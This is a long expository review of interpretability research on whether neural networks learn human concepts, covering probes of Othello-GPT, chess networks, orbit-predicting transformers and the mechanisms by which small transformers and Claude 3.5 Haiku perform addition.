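A little algebra shows why a linear probe can read one coding and miss the other. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If $c$ is 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

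$$c = m \times t$$

Suppose, as a simplification, that a linear probe has to recover a disc's colour from $m$ and $t$ in the network's activity. The probe computes a score $w_1 m + w_2 t + b$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both 1 or both −1. The scores for these two cases add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be positive. A disc is white when $m$ and $t$ differ, and those two scores also add up to $2b$, so $b$ must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ to recover the colour, which explains why it succeeded. The linear probe could still tell occupied squares from empty ones, so it did better than guessing.

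The new coding also made interventions simpler. Nanda and colleagues could push a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty" by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, instead of making many small adjustments. The network averaged 0.10 errors when they changed the owner of a disc this way, about as few as with the earlier method, and 0.02 when they erased a disc. They also found parts of the network that drew information only from every second move, as one would expect if it was sorting moves by player.

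Garg's later method for reading probe scores shows how much difference the labels make. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a score means little until we know what simple information about the input already predicts (the floor) and what the full input could predict (the ceiling):

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Nanda and colleagues report that guessing the most common state of each square at each point in a game is right 61.8% of the time, which can serve as a baseline. Perfect accuracy is possible because the moves fully determine the board. Their best linear probe for colour closes about 35% of the gap between this baseline and 100%, and their probe for "mine" and "yours" closes about 99%. Garg revisited four well-known probing studies, including the Othello work, and concluded that some of their claims hold up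 against a baseline computed from the input text alone, but that the text largely explains others.

If Li and colleagues had used only linear probes, they might reasonably have concluded that the network hardly tracked the board. The network did encode the board, but it coded discs as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white, which were the labels they were looking for. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions", but add that the relative coding makes sense in hindsight, since both players follow the same rules. With this coding, a network can use one rule for legal moves instead of learning a separate one for each colour.

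The better coding was still a human one, since every Othello player knows which discs are hers. Someone only had to think of testing for it. A category that people have no word for would be much harder to find this way, because a probe needs labelled examples. A failed probe is therefore only weak evidence that a network lacks a concept or that it represents things in a way alien to people.

Even whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which quantity we look for. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and represents the square of the distance between two objects, the quantity used in Newton's law. This representation is linear in squared distance, but someone looking for distance would call it non-linear.

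### Many local rules

A person following an Othello game updates the board after each move. Othello-GPT can't do this over a whole game. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need one layer for each move, up to 60, to apply the changes one after another, and Othello-GPT has eight. It has to work out each position from the full list of moves in a few steps, using methods that look quite unlike a player's.

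Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a unit in an early layer that earlier researchers had identified. When a player has just placed a disc at A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, this unit pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is a rule of thumb that covers only one stretch of one column. Other parts of the network sometimes have to correct the result, because the move may have captured discs along a different line and left those three squares unchanged.

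If the network relies only on many rules like this, it may have nothing that corresponds to the general rule of trapping discs in a line, which a child can learn quickly and apply anywhere on the board. The objection resembles the worry about evenness in decimal numerals. A large enough collection of special cases gives the same answers as the general rule in nearly every game, so a low rate of illegal moves doesn't show which one the network uses.

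To find out how much of the network works by such rules, Singh and colleagues tried to predict each unit's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one layer, these rules accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity. They then switched off the units that responded to a particular line of discs. For moves away from the centre, the probability of a move that was legal because of that line fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.76% when the same move was legal because of a different line. This difference shows that the units do what their rules describe. But the move usually kept much of its probability, so the network must have other ways of computing that it is legal.

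Some of those other ways are less local. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar, also from 2025, which identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one turn to the next and don't fit the pattern of compact rules. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, based on a bachelor's thesis, describes captures by their direction, the number of discs to turn over, and the square where the line ends. This is closer to a rulebook's account, although it still requires many separate cases.

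The network may also sometimes predict legal moves without using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete, correct board. Nearly every empty square is a legal move late in a game, so a shortcut such as choosing empty squares would often work. Yet when they altered the represented board in the second half of games, the predictions still followed the change, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the intervention. The network seems to use both the shortcut and the board representation.

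The objection therefore works better against some concepts than others. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT has a single representation of trapping a line of discs, and its many local rules suggest that it may not. But experiments that edited the network's internal record of the board show that those rules help build, and then use, a shared record of which player owns each disc. If the rules led straight from the list of moves to the next legal move, changing that record would not have affected the network's predictions. A person and the network keep track of the same facts about a position but compute them differently.

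Whether this amounts to understanding is a separate question. Wu (2026) argues in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that a system that uses one representation well may still be unable to construct another for a new domain.

### How far the result extends

Later work has repeated the basic finding in other networks. Singh and colleagues report that Hazineh and others found linear representations of the board even in a single-layer transformer, though they were stronger in deeper networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and learned very similar features. They report accuracies of up to 99% in a test that matched the models' representations to the board without labelled examples.

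*MetaOthello* (2026) trained some models on one variant of Othello and others on a mixture of two. Linear probes could decode whether a square was "mine", "yours" or "empty" in every variant, though somewhat less accurately in the models trained on a mixture. This relative coding is now a standard starting point. For example, *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) uses it from the outset and edits the represented board under several sets of rules.

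The choice of training games matters more than the choice of network. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, summarise a result by Vafa and colleagues about networks trained on championship games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and so to the same legal moves. The championship-trained network sometimes predicted a move after one such sequence and rejected it after another. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced contained illegal moves. The network trained on random games didn't have this problem. Experts play a small and unusual selection of possible games, so a network can predict their moves fairly well by relying on familiar sequences. Researchers can also use a different test, the inductive bias probe, to check whether such networks group sequences by the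 position they lead to.

This matters for language models because human writing is more like championship games than random ones. People write about a narrow selection of possible situations, and in familiar ways. The random games in the best-known Othello experiment included positions that no sensible player would reach, so training on them favoured tracking the board far more than training on championship games would have.

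Even the network trained on random games becomes less reliable as a game goes on. Cao and colleagues measured the total probability it gave to illegal moves, rather than checking only its top choice, and found that this total rose to 7.1% near the end of the game. They also inserted illegal moves into the game record and found that linear probes of the network's activity could be used to detect whether a move was legal and, if not, which rule it broke. They left open whether the network uses this information when it predicts a move.

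### Strategic ideas in chess

The rules of a game determine its positions, but not the ideas people use to play it well. In chess, an outpost is a square deep in the opponent's territory where a knight can sit protected by a pawn, and an open file is a column without pawns. The rules mention neither, and a strong player might in principle do without both. Such ideas are therefore a better test than positions of whether a machine arrives at human concepts that its task doesn't explicitly require.

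The first prominent evidence came from AlphaZero, a system introduced in 2017 that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. Li and colleagues note that its designers gave it the board and the rules but no human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues trained probes for human chess concepts at different layers of the network and stages of its training, and could decode many of them. Lovering and colleagues found something similar in a version that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. A system trained without human games can't have picked up these concepts by imitating people, so the studies lend some support to Wentworth's idea that different minds will find the same categories useful.

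But AlphaZero receives the board as input, which Othello-GPT never did. Many chess concepts are easy to calculate from the position, so a probe could calculate them from a record of the position in the network's activity, even if the network never does. Decoding an idea from AlphaZero is therefore weaker evidence than decoding the board from Othello-GPT, unless a control shows that the probe couldn't have found the idea in the input. The probes also tested only for ideas that people had already named. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that chess players could learn from it.

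More recently, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached the less reassuring conclusion that a chess network's representations become increasingly alien with depth. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, they examined a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They probed four of its 18 layers for six ideas, including knight outposts, control of the centre, and open files and diagonals. In the second and fifth layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85% of the time for the clearest ideas. By the fifteenth, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65%.

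The probes were trained on pairs of positions, one with the idea and one without it, so a probe that detected nothing would still be right 50% of the time by guessing. An accuracy of 85% is therefore 70% of the way from guessing to perfect accuracy, and 65% is 30% of the way.

The researchers also tested whether probes could still detect the ideas in Chess960, a form of chess that shuffles the pieces on the back row and so makes memorised openings useless. They trained the probes on ordinary positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions labelled by experts. The table gives the range of accuracies across the six ideas for each kind of probe. A concept vector is a direction in the network's activity along which positions with a given idea score higher than positions without it.

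| Probe | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 77–86% | 71–77% |
| Logistic regression | 71–82% | 63–73% |
| Small neural network reading all tokens | 57–67% | 52–59% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drop of 10 to 20% and infer that the network relies on memorised patterns. In percentage points, the drop is smaller, averaging 7.6 and staying below 10 in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Each idea was tested on only 40 Chess960 positions, and with that few, chance alone would typically move the score of a probe with 75% long-run accuracy by about seven points. A probe fitted to ordinary positions may also have picked up features peculiar to them, even if the network's own representation carries over. The experiment shows that the ideas are somewhat harder to decode in unfamiliar positions, but it does not show why.

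### What a fall in decodability can mean

The fall from the early layers to the late ones is larger and needs a different explanation. Lomasov and colleagues favour the view that the network gradually replaces human ideas with its own, but it may instead use the human ideas early and then discard them. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the move has been chosen, such as putting a knight on an outpost, the network no longer needs a record of why. Something similar happens on a small scale in Othello-GPT, where the error of the probe with a hidden layer falls steadily to 1.7% in the seventh layer and then rises to 4.6% in the eighth, just before the network outputs its prediction. Nobody takes that rise as a sign that Othello-GPT has stopped representing the board in a human way.

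The information may also remain in a form that the probe can't read, as the colours did in Othello, or move to another part of the activity. Two of the three chess probes read the activity at only one token, so they could miss information that had moved to other tokens. The third read all the tokens, but its accuracy was about 20 points lower than that of the concept vectors, even on ordinary chess. It could have matched the logistic regression by ignoring every token except the one that the regression read, so its training evidently failed to find a good solution from the available examples. Since changing the probe lowers accuracy by about as much as moving from early to late layers does, a low score in a late layer doesn't show that the idea has gone.

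The high early scores are also open to doubt. The network's input lists every piece's position, and the researchers appended the chosen move. A probe for whether the pawns on the left side of the board are advancing might therefore succeed in the second layer largely because the activity still preserves which piece is moving. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for an untrained network and no floor like the one Garg recommends. Without at least one of these, we can't tell how much of the 85% reflects anything the network has learned about chess.

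The study also examined only one network. Its late layers are closer to the chosen move than its early ones, but that doesn't make them a stronger player. To find out whether networks' ideas become less human as the networks get better at chess, researchers would have to compare weaker and stronger networks.

An intervention would help more than another probe. Researchers could push the activity in the fifth layer towards "knight outpost" in positions where the network rated several moves about equally. If it then began to choose moves that put knights on such squares or protected them there, it would be using the human idea, and the later fall in decodability might only mean that the network had already used the idea by that point. If its moves stayed the same however hard the researchers pushed, the early probes had probably found a fact about the position that the network does not use.

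## A predictor of planetary orbits and the concept of force

It is hard to tell from a chess network's moves, or even from probes of its activity, whether it uses players' ideas. Planetary motion is a cleaner case, because physics has two sets of concepts that predict it equally well, and both come with exact formulas. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His categories are geometric, such as how long and wide the ellipse is, which way it points, and how long the planet takes to go round. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained the same paths in terms of masses and forces. By his law of gravitation, a planet of mass $m_1$ and a sun of mass $m_2$, at a distance $r$ from each other, attract each other with the force

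$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant. A planet bound to its sun by this force follows Kepler's ellipse, so a record of one planet's positions fits both accounts. Newton's categories also cover tides, falling apples, and comets that pass the sun once and never return.

### A network trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. The input was a list of positions at regular intervals of either a week or six months. The researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network predicted the next position as a language model predicts the next word.

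It predicted the planets' positions very well, even for solar systems not in its training data. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions. For predictions a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

None of this required the concept of force. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on one another, and the researchers calculated each path from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. Because every path in the training data was an ellipse, Kepler's categories were enough to predict them all.

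A system could start with even fewer categories than Kepler had. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* imagines that an inventor presents Emperor Rudolf II, Kepler's patron, with a mechanical neural network that draws smooth curves through the recorded longitudes and latitudes of Mars. The paper argues that the curves would still encode the ellipse that Mars follows, although nobody had given the machine the concept of an ellipse.

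### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues tested which categories their network relied on by looking at how it learned something new. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to adopt some kinds of rule rather than others when several fit the data. A physicist who had to predict an unfamiliar quantity from a few measurements would probably guess that it depended on masses, distances and speeds. If the network's predictions are based on the same quantities, it should extrapolate in a similar way.

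The test, called an inductive bias probe, starts with a postulated state, meaning the facts that are supposed to determine what can happen next. The researchers create many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state. They fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, continuing its training on the new examples. They then compare each copy's predictions for other inputs.

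In the simplest version, each state gets an output of 0 or 1 at random. Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that input $x$ leads to, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the output for $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$. The two scores are probabilities over random datasets and pairs of inputs:

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-P\big(\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big)$$

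R-IB is high if the network treats inputs in the same state alike, and D-IB is high if it treats inputs in different states differently. The test needs both measures because a network that gave the same output for every input would get a perfect R-IB.

As a toy example, imagine a counter that starts at position 1 on a line and moves right (R) or left (L). The sequences R and RRL both end at position 2, while RR ends at position 3. Suppose that four fine-tuned copies give these outputs:

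| Copy | R (position 2) | RRL (position 2) | RR (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three of the four copies give R and RRL the same output, so R-IB is 0.75. Comparing R and RRL each with RR across the four copies gives eight pairs of outputs, five of which differ, so D-IB is 0.625. The fourth copy groups R with RR, as it would if it used the last move instead of the position. Even a network that tracked positions perfectly would have a raw D-IB of only about 0.5, because two different positions receive the same random output half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore report rescaled scores, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

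Planets' masses, positions and velocities vary continuously, so for orbits the researchers used outputs that were simple functions of those quantities. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the network on 100 examples each and compared them with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

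### A different law of force for each sample

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network could predict force. They fine-tuned it on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. An oracle given the same 1% did well by looking up the two labelled points with the most similar true state, so the labels were sufficient for a system that used the true state.

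Next they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They ran a symbolic regression on the results, which is a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated the search on five samples of orbits, with these results:

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2/r^2$ |
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\times\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
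| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples. Three of the network's five formulas don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample.

The table is good evidence that no simple law describes the network's answers, but it doesn't show that the network was computing these formulas, because symbolic regression returns its best formula even when nothing fits well. In the simulations, a planet has at most a thousandth of our sun's mass, and if $m_1$ is in solar masses, the second formula gives about 0.54 for every planet. The third swings up and down so fast as the mass changes that it is close to random.

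The comparison with the oracle is also a little unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network could hardly infer it from positions, whereas the oracle received it as an input. The researchers partly made up for this by including the true force at two points of every test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Either point is enough to determine the combined effect of the masses on that orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The search then gave $m_1/e^r$, which falls with distance but isn't Newton's law. In the solar-system test they rescaled the forces along each orbit, which removes the effect of mass, and the network did badly on that test too.

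### Positions on a line and on an Othello board

The same study applied the simpler version of the probe to Othello and to a line of up to five positions, where each move goes left, goes right or stays put. On both tasks, the transformer's top prediction was legal at least 99.9% of the time, but its scores on the inductive bias probe were much lower. The table compares this transformer with one that began the same small tasks from random weights.

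| Task | Earlier training | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five positions | none | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line of five positions | predicting moves | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello | none | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello | predicting moves | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning to predict Othello moves barely changed the first score and lowered the second. The scores also depended on the type of network. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates a running memory, scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the line after learning to predict moves.

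The Othello result can be reconciled with the interventions on Othello-GPT, where editing the represented board changed the predicted moves. A network can represent the board and also keep information about the moves that led to it, and fine-tuning on 100 examples may use either. The probe measures whether a network relies on the board when it learns a new task, which is a stricter requirement than using the board to predict moves.

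Vafa and colleagues' own results suggest that training on moves gave the transformer useful information about the board. When they fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the earlier training. Among the five types of network they tested, those with better probe scores also tended to do better on such tasks, though the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and five is a small sample.

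They also looked for what the networks might be using to group positions instead of the full state, and found evidence that it was the set of legal next moves. On the five-position line, the three middle positions all allow the same moves, while each end rules one out. The transformer's D-IB was 0.626 for pairs of positions that allowed the same moves and 0.710 for other pairs. The gap was wider in Othello, where the figures were 0.458 and 0.625. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole Othello board, it often got some discs wrong but still gave a board with exactly the right legal moves.

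Predicting one move ahead encourages this grouping, although a good predictor can't rely on it entirely. Positions 2 and 4 allow the same next move, but after a move to the left, only a counter that started at position 4 can move left again. A network that treated the two positions as identical would soon predict illegal moves.

### Three design choices

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network, starting with its tokens. Before training, nothing in the network marks bin 3,500 as closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, so it has to learn the layout of space from the order in which tokens appear. Liu and colleagues searched the token representations of the earlier team's released, trained network for a direction that matched the real coordinate. The best directions had an $R^2$ of about 0.86, where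 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. When they plotted a circular orbit using these representations, it appeared as four blurred clouds. A network can't calculate $1/r^2$ accurately if it has no reliable way to measure $r$.

Small experiments with waves along a single line showed how much the number of bins mattered. With $D$ training tokens and $V$ bins, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

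$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Enlarging the token representations made little difference beyond about eight numbers each.

The obvious remedy is to use ordinary numbers for the network's input and output coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was probably because small errors build up when a network continues from its own predictions, until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the noise level and the number of bins each tuned, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every amount of data tested. Without the noise, tokens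 could still work better when there was plenty of data.

Even with better coordinates, whether the network learned Newton's categories depended on a third choice, how many past positions it received as input. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and its components, and for properties of the ellipse such as its length, width and direction. The table gives the approximate $R^2$ from the best layer.

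| Past positions visible | Force | Properties of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour force. If $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\mathbf a_t$ its acceleration and $\Delta t$ the time between steps, then

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} + \mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, with an acceleration of 1 and time steps of 0.2, as can happen in Liu and colleagues' simulations. It is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. A network that sees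 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to all of them and predict the next position by continuing along it.

The ellipse-fitting network also predicted better over many steps, because a fit to 100 points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. Choosing the better predictor would therefore have meant choosing the less Newtonian network.

### Kepler, Newton or neither

These results show that a designer can push a network towards one set of human categories or the other without giving it either set. They also weaken the argument that accurate prediction leads every learner to the same concepts, because changing how much of the past the network received as input changed which concepts a probe found most clearly.

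It is less certain that the short-context network has Newton's concept of force. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, every sun has the same mass and the planet's mass plays no part. The force on a planet of unit mass numerically equals its acceleration, so a probe's success can't show which of the two the network represents, just as evenness can't be separated from the last digit in decimal numerals. Part of Newton's concept is that the same force accelerates a heavier body less, and nothing in this training data depends on that. The researchers also didn't change the represented force to see whether the prediction changed. In the example above, doubling it should move the predicted position from 0.980 to 0.940 along the first coordinate.

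Orbits that escape the sun would provide another test, because they aren't ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that fits ellipses would fail outside the kind of data it was trained on, while one that computes forces would succeed. But success would not prove that a network computes forces. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) describes an algorithm that trained only on elliptical orbits and then correctly predicted escaping ones. It used a field theory that it had fitted to the data, rather than Kepler's ellipses or Newton's laws.

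### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning, the method behind the original result, may destroy the knowledge that researchers want to measure, because it changes the network's weights. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe that left the network unchanged. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true force in 50 tests on systems outside the training range.

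| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The unchanged network evidently contained much more information about force than the fine-tuned one could use. Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the representations of speed and distance in the deeper layers but left that of the star's mass intact. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the solar-system test best, because Vafa and colleagues say that the stars in their larger set varied in mass.

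The objection shows that failing an inductive bias probe doesn't prove that a network lacks information about force, but it doesn't show that the network has Newton's concept. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, which is lower than the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues measured for force in the network they considered Keplerian. The probe did much worse for Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4. The baselines also didn't include an untrained network, and nobody changed the force representation to see whether the predicted orbit changed with it.

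The two teams also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues tested what the network relied on when it had to learn from a few examples, while Internò and colleagues tested what a researcher could read from it. If the network has a fairly good signal for force but doesn't use it when a new task requires it, that is still a serious weakness for a scientist who hopes to adapt the network to new problems. Gentler methods of adaptation might avoid this weakness.

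### A model that has read the textbooks

One objection, which is largely right, is that a network trained only on coordinates tells us little about a language model trained on thousands of explanations of force. The orbit network's data showed the effects of force in a single setting, where ellipses were enough. A language model's training text also covers bridges, car crashes, rockets and tides, and Kepler's ellipses don't help with most of those. The argument from compactness implies that training favours one concept covering all these cases much more strongly in a language model than in the orbit network.

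Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken all three. For each of five simulated systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the others. The prompt stated that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin, but it called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force. Most of the predictions were poor. Symbolic regression on them found simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network, but none was Newton's law.

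A physics student who guessed what the numbers represented would find the task easy. In the researchers' example prompt, the outcome is 0.0000291 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). Multiplying that outcome by the squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212. A second labelled point gives the same product, as an inverse-square law requires. Each missing value is therefore 0.0212 divided by the squared distance at that position. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), it is about 0.0000323.

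Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the models' training text, so their failure is some evidence that knowing a law from text doesn't guarantee recognising a case of it in unlabelled data. But the test covered only five systems, and each model had to write out hundreds of small numbers in one answer. A model might have failed because it didn't recognise the outcomes as forces, or because it did but then made arithmetic mistakes. Repeating the test with the word "force" in the prompt would help to separate these explanations. If the predictions became accurate, the models could apply the law but had not recognised where it applied. If they stayed poor, asking for a single value would make it easier to tell whether the model knew which calculation to do.

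## How a model adds and how it says it adds

A language model can state a textbook law and still fail to apply it to unlabelled numbers. Addition allows a closer check, because researchers can compare the method a model describes with the steps it carries out. Any recent chatbot can explain how to add 36 and 59 by the school method. A pupil adds the last digits, 6 and 9, to get 15, then writes 5 and carries 1. Adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 gives 9, so the answer is 95.

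### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" without writing out any steps. They built a substitute for the model out of millions of features, each responding to some property of the input. By following how one feature influenced another, they found two main paths.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. Some features respond to adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and they activate features for a sum near 92. The second path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 6 and another for numbers ending in 9 activate a third feature for that pair of endings, which favours sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

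The last-digit path resembles the first step of the school method, and the model has in effect memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have. But neither path has a step that corresponds to carrying the 1, because the tens digit comes from the estimate. The answer is right as long as the estimate is off by less than five. An estimate of 89 would lead to 85, the same answer a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. An estimate of 101 would lead to 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. A single answer of 85 therefore couldn't distinguish the methods, but a large collection of wrong answers could help to do so.

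The researchers checked the paths by changing activity in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of nine plus nine. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92, so the paths are not the whole mechanism. The substitute also reproduces Haiku's activity with an error of about 22% on the researchers' measure, so the experiments on the real model matter more than the map.

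The model also uses the feature for the endings 6 and 9 outside sums written with a plus sign. In one example, it had to predict the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the model had only memorised strings such as "36+59=95", we would not expect it to use the same feature here.

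The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The same features were active when it answered 95 in this conversation as in the bare sum, so the reply was roughly right about the last digit and wrong about the carrying. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate.

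### Addition by rotation

Researchers have a more complete account of a much smaller network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers return to zero after reaching a fixed limit, as on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz describe one that used the numbers 0 to 112, so that 55 plus 71 was 13. Nobody gave it the rules of addition, and it began to answer new sums correctly only after about 10,000 passes through its training examples.

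It had learned to treat each number as a rotation. With a limit of $p$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $x = 2\pi a/p$, and $b$ becomes $y = 2\pi b/p$. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them using two identities:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y$$

$$\sin(x+y)=\sin x\cos y+\cos x\sin y$$

Take nine plus five on a clock that counts to 12, where each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. Five is 150 degrees, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give

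$$\cos(x+y)=0\times(-0.866)-(-1)\times 0.5=0.5$$

$$\sin(x+y)=(-1)\times(-0.866)+0\times 0.5=0.866$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, the angle for two o'clock. There is no need to subtract 12 from 14, because a rotation of 420 degrees ends in the same place as one of 60 degrees.

The network scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to the total. On a single circle with 113 positions, the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as well as it does. The network therefore repeats the calculation on several circles, each with a different number of turns, and adds the scores. The table shows how this works for 55 plus 71, using one circle with a single turn over the whole range and another with 20 turns, chosen as an illustration.

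| Possible answer | One turn | Twenty turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
| 19 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The first circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the second barely separates it from 30. Together they separate both pairs, but 19 is still fairly close to 13. The network that Beckmann and Queloz describe used five circles.

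Nanda and colleagues confirmed the method by examining the weights and by removing parts of the calculation to see how the answers changed. The identities are standard trigonometry, but schools don't teach addition this way. The network still has a general method, since it can add pairs of numbers it never saw in training. A correct answer to a new sum is therefore evidence against memorisation, but it isn't evidence that the model is carrying digits.

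Multiplication on the same kind of clock at first seemed to require a much messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the mathematical tool that researchers used, which suited addition. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the network was converting products into sums. As with the colours in Othello, the representation looked complicated until researchers looked for the right quantity. When the limit is seven, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 (after subtracting sevens). Six is $3^3$ and four is $3^4$, so multiplying them means adding the exponents, which gives $3^7$. The powers repeat every six steps, so $3^7$ equals $3^1$, or three, which is also the remainder when 24 is divided by seven.

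### Circles in language models

Large language models also use circles when they add ordinary numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The helix combines several circles with a straight line along which numbers increase. The models add using a version of the clock method.

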